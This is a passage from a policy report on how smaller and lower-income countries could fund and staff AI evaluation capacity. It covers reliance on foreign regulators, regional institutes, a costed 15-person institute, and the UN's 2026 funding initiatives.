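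A large developer may decide that a small country's contract is not worth the trouble. India, a far larger market, told technology companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the demand after the industry objected. But that rule covered every launch, whereas a purchase contract covers a single sale, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. Dias also warns that poor countries that regulate foreign AI companies could face diplomatic retaliation, which they are less able to withstand than the EU is. A purchasing condition that applies to every bidder, local or foreign, is less likely to provoke retaliation.

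Governments can gain bargaining power by buying together. Latin American and Caribbean countries have done this with vaccines since the late 1970s, through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. A ministry that can't find partners can ask a local company to host an open-weight model. The company could agree to every term except providing the developer's raw results, so the ministry would have to do more of the testing itself. Neither solution helps with products that citizens use but the government doesn't buy.

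### When can a country rely on another regulator?

A small institute can save work by using other regulators' assessments. In this practice, called reliance, a regulator gives weight to someone else's assessment but makes its own decision and is responsible for it. Two examples, in crops and medicines, have run for more than a decade.

A 2010 Vietnamese decree gives the agriculture ministry two ways to certify a genetically modified crop for food or animal feed. A domestic committee can assess the crop, or the ministry can accept it if at least five developed countries have approved it for the same use without finding a risk. The ministry issued its first certificates, for four types of maize, in August 2014, and has since approved dozens of modified crops. Vietnam still required trials in its own fields before a crop could be planted. This division is sensible because pigs digest imported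 maize in much the same way in Vietnam as in the United States, but the insects in the fields differ.

The certificates show that a country with limited resources can reach decisions this way, but they don't show that the decisions were right. Five approvals may all depend on the same company's studies, as the 17 approvals of South Africa's drought-tolerant maize largely did. Officials also learn less from counting approvals than from reading an assessment.

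The World Health Organization (WHO) gives medicines regulators much more to read. It assesses medicines, mainly for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and inspects the factories that make them. Since 2012 it has shared its full reports with national regulators when the manufacturer agrees. Regulators keep the reports confidential, confirm that the product they are offered is the one WHO assessed, and aim to decide within 90 days. They can still reject the product. By the early 2020s more than 50 regulators had joined the scheme and registered hundreds of products through it. Ahonkhai and colleagues found in *PLOS ONE* in 2016 that, under ordinary procedures, new medicines and vaccines typically reached final approval in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after a company's first application to any regulator.

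The scheme works partly because large funds for HIV and malaria medicines generally buy only products that WHO or a strict national regulator has approved, which gives manufacturers a reason to share their data. AI procurement could create the same incentive.

Relying on other countries' assessments also spreads their mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world had largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. China, Indonesia and the EU had kept the power to ground the aircraft themselves, and after the second crash they did so before the United States.

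AI institutes could copy much of the WHO scheme. Under a confidentiality agreement, Britain's institute could give Kenya's a full report on a model's hacking abilities, including the exact version tested and the safeguards in place. Kenyan staff would confirm that the model on sale in Nairobi was the same one, then decide what to tell hospitals and banks. The developer would have to consent, and so might the American government. The report would also have to arrive before the developer replaced the model. No AI body yet has the WHO's standing with both companies and poorer governments.

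Some proposals go further than reliance. The *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records support for mutual recognition as a way to reduce the burden on companies and avoid locking developing countries into one set of rules. Cai and Guan want regions to recognise one another's testing tools. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk. Common tools and categories would make foreign reports easier to use, but a country that formally recognises another's results may have to accept a conclusion it would not have reached itself. A small institute should prefer reliance until it has the experience to judge which partners deserve more trust.

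### One African institute or several groups of neighbours?

Segun and colleagues propose an AI safety institute for all of Africa. It would test models developed on the continent, study risks such as political manipulation, advise governments and represent African priorities abroad. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, and work with universities and civil society. In the same plan, they call for test sets in more than 25 African languages. They give no budget for the institute and do not explain who would fund it.

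A continental institute could do things that few African countries can afford alone. It could keep powerful computers in use all year, employ a specialist in biological risks and negotiate with developers on behalf of a large market. But it would have difficulty finding someone in each country to act on its findings. Segun and colleagues cite an index that covered 41 African countries and found no evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 30 of them. A report from a distant institute could easily go unread there. Still, those 30 countries are unlikely to set up their own institutes soon, so a shared one may be the only kind they get.

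Countries could start by evaluating AI models jointly with a few neighbours, as some medicines regulators have done with drugs. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess applications together. Staff from one country write the first report, staff from another check it, and each government makes its own decision. Other countries in southern Africa joined later. Every participant gets practice on real cases, which a central institute would not guarantee.

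For AI, language is a natural basis for such groups. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share Kiswahili tests and take turns leading them. In Southeast Asia, AI Singapore, a national research programme, already maintains a benchmark called SEA-HELM that covers several of the region's languages. A continental institute would then be most useful for storing tests, renting out computing time and employing rare specialists. The GEF's first evaluator recommended similar regional centres for biosafety, but nobody built them. Each government may want to host the centre, and a group can stall when one member stops paying.

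### An illustrative institute of 15 people

A hypothetical institute in a lower-middle-income country such as Kenya might employ a director, four engineers, three specialists in health, education and fraud, three test writers who between them speak the main national languages, a statistician, a procurement lawyer, an administrator in charge of security, and someone who reads foreign reports on hacking and biological risks.

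| Item | Basis for the figure | US$ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 people at an average of $50,000 | 750,000 |
| Part-time clinicians, teachers and translators | 5,000 hours at $20 | 100,000 |
| Tokens for ordinary tests | 20 runs of a test like the clinic example, at $1,200 each | 24,000 |
| Tokens for testing agents | One test of 12,000 runs at the higher price | 120,000 |
| Rented processors | Three months at $64,000 | 192,000 |
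| Office, security, travel and outside legal advice | Allowance | 150,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | 133,600 |
| Total | | 1,469,600 |

The processor price is the top of the range that Dias gives for Google's cloud service, which starts at about $500 a month. The token budget is generous for ordinary tests. When Stanford University researchers ran their broad HELM benchmark on 30 models, they spent $38,001 on access to the closed ones. Dias also reports that Britain's institute received $65 million in 2025 and Canada's $36.5 million, while India and Brazil initially allocated roughly $2 million and $7 million to such work. The illustrative institute would cost less than India's initial allocation.

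In a year the team could build five new tests for ministries and run 15 repeat tests as models changed. A test like the clinic example takes about 725 hours to prepare and check, so five would take 3,625 hours. Even if real tests took three times as long, the five would use about 40% of the 27,000 hours that 15 people work in a year. The staff would spend the rest on repeat tests, samples of suppliers' results, complaints from the public, joint exercises and advice to ministries about foreign reports.

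The institute would leave tests for biological weapons and advanced hacking, and all testing of unreleased models, to larger institutes abroad. It would examine the internals of the largest open-weight models only during the three months when it had rented the processors. If money ran short, it could drop the processors and the agent test and continue on about $1.1 million.

Losing people is a bigger danger than running out of computing time. Dias reports that skilled professionals often leave developing countries for better pay. A team with four engineers would suffer badly if two left for a foreign company. Raising the average cost of a permanent employee to $80,000 would bring the total to just under $2 million. Joint posts with universities might also help, since some researchers want to teach and publish.

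The institute would also need suitable privacy rules. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, told Dias that data protection laws had forced it to use complicated and expensive methods for assessing AI safety, and that anonymised data would have protected people equally well for much less. The law that creates the institute should specify what personal data it may use in tests and how it must protect that data.

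A 2% charge on AI contracts would cover the institute's full budget only if the government spent about $73 million a year on AI. Most small countries will therefore need a national budget line, with fees as a supplement. If three neighbouring countries shared the institute, each would pay about $490,000 a year.

### What have the UN and the 2026 summits funded?

The UN has repeatedly promised to help poorer countries build AI capacity. Its *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI expertise to those that develop leading models. It concludes that returns in the two lowest tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment, so domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy may have to pay for the basics. It lists computing, data, models, skills, national strategies and cooperation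 as needs, but does not list testing separately.

Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists ways to raise the money, including joint financing with development banks, debt relief in return for spending on AI, bonds that bring forward donors' future pledges, and grants that depend on results. Such grants could suit an evaluation institute if they rewarded tests completed and published, but they would damage it if they rewarded the number of AI products a country adopted.

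At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to give developing countries better access to skills, data and computing. *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the $3 billion as a target, not a donor pledge.

Two further initiatives followed in Geneva in July. Institutions from 19 countries and organisations formed a UN-backed network for AI training and cooperation. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) describes plans for shared courses and wider access to open computing and data, and lists institutions from Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal and the African Union among the signatories. Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance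 Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Neither account gives a budget.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the day after the network's launch, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the co-chairs stressed the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as access to it. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN's scientific panel had just warned that poorer countries might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and that developers still ran many safety assessments themselves. Officials have therefore recognised the problem, but evaluators still need funding.

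The clearest record of actual commitments comes from a smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. Its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports $8.6 million in total commitments from governments and foundations by March 2026, more than two years after the fund's launch. That sum covers all the fund's work, including digital public services and open-source software. On AI, the fund supported the creation of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and it is now raising money to run the panel and help delegates from developing countries travel to the Dialogue. This may well improve international discussion, but it does not give any country a team that can test a chatbot.

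The two funds have different purposes, and governments also support AI projects outside the UN, such as the Italian computing time offered in Nairobi. Still, the smaller fund's entire $8.6 million would keep the illustrative institute open for just under six years, while one per cent of the $3 billion target would keep four open for five years each.
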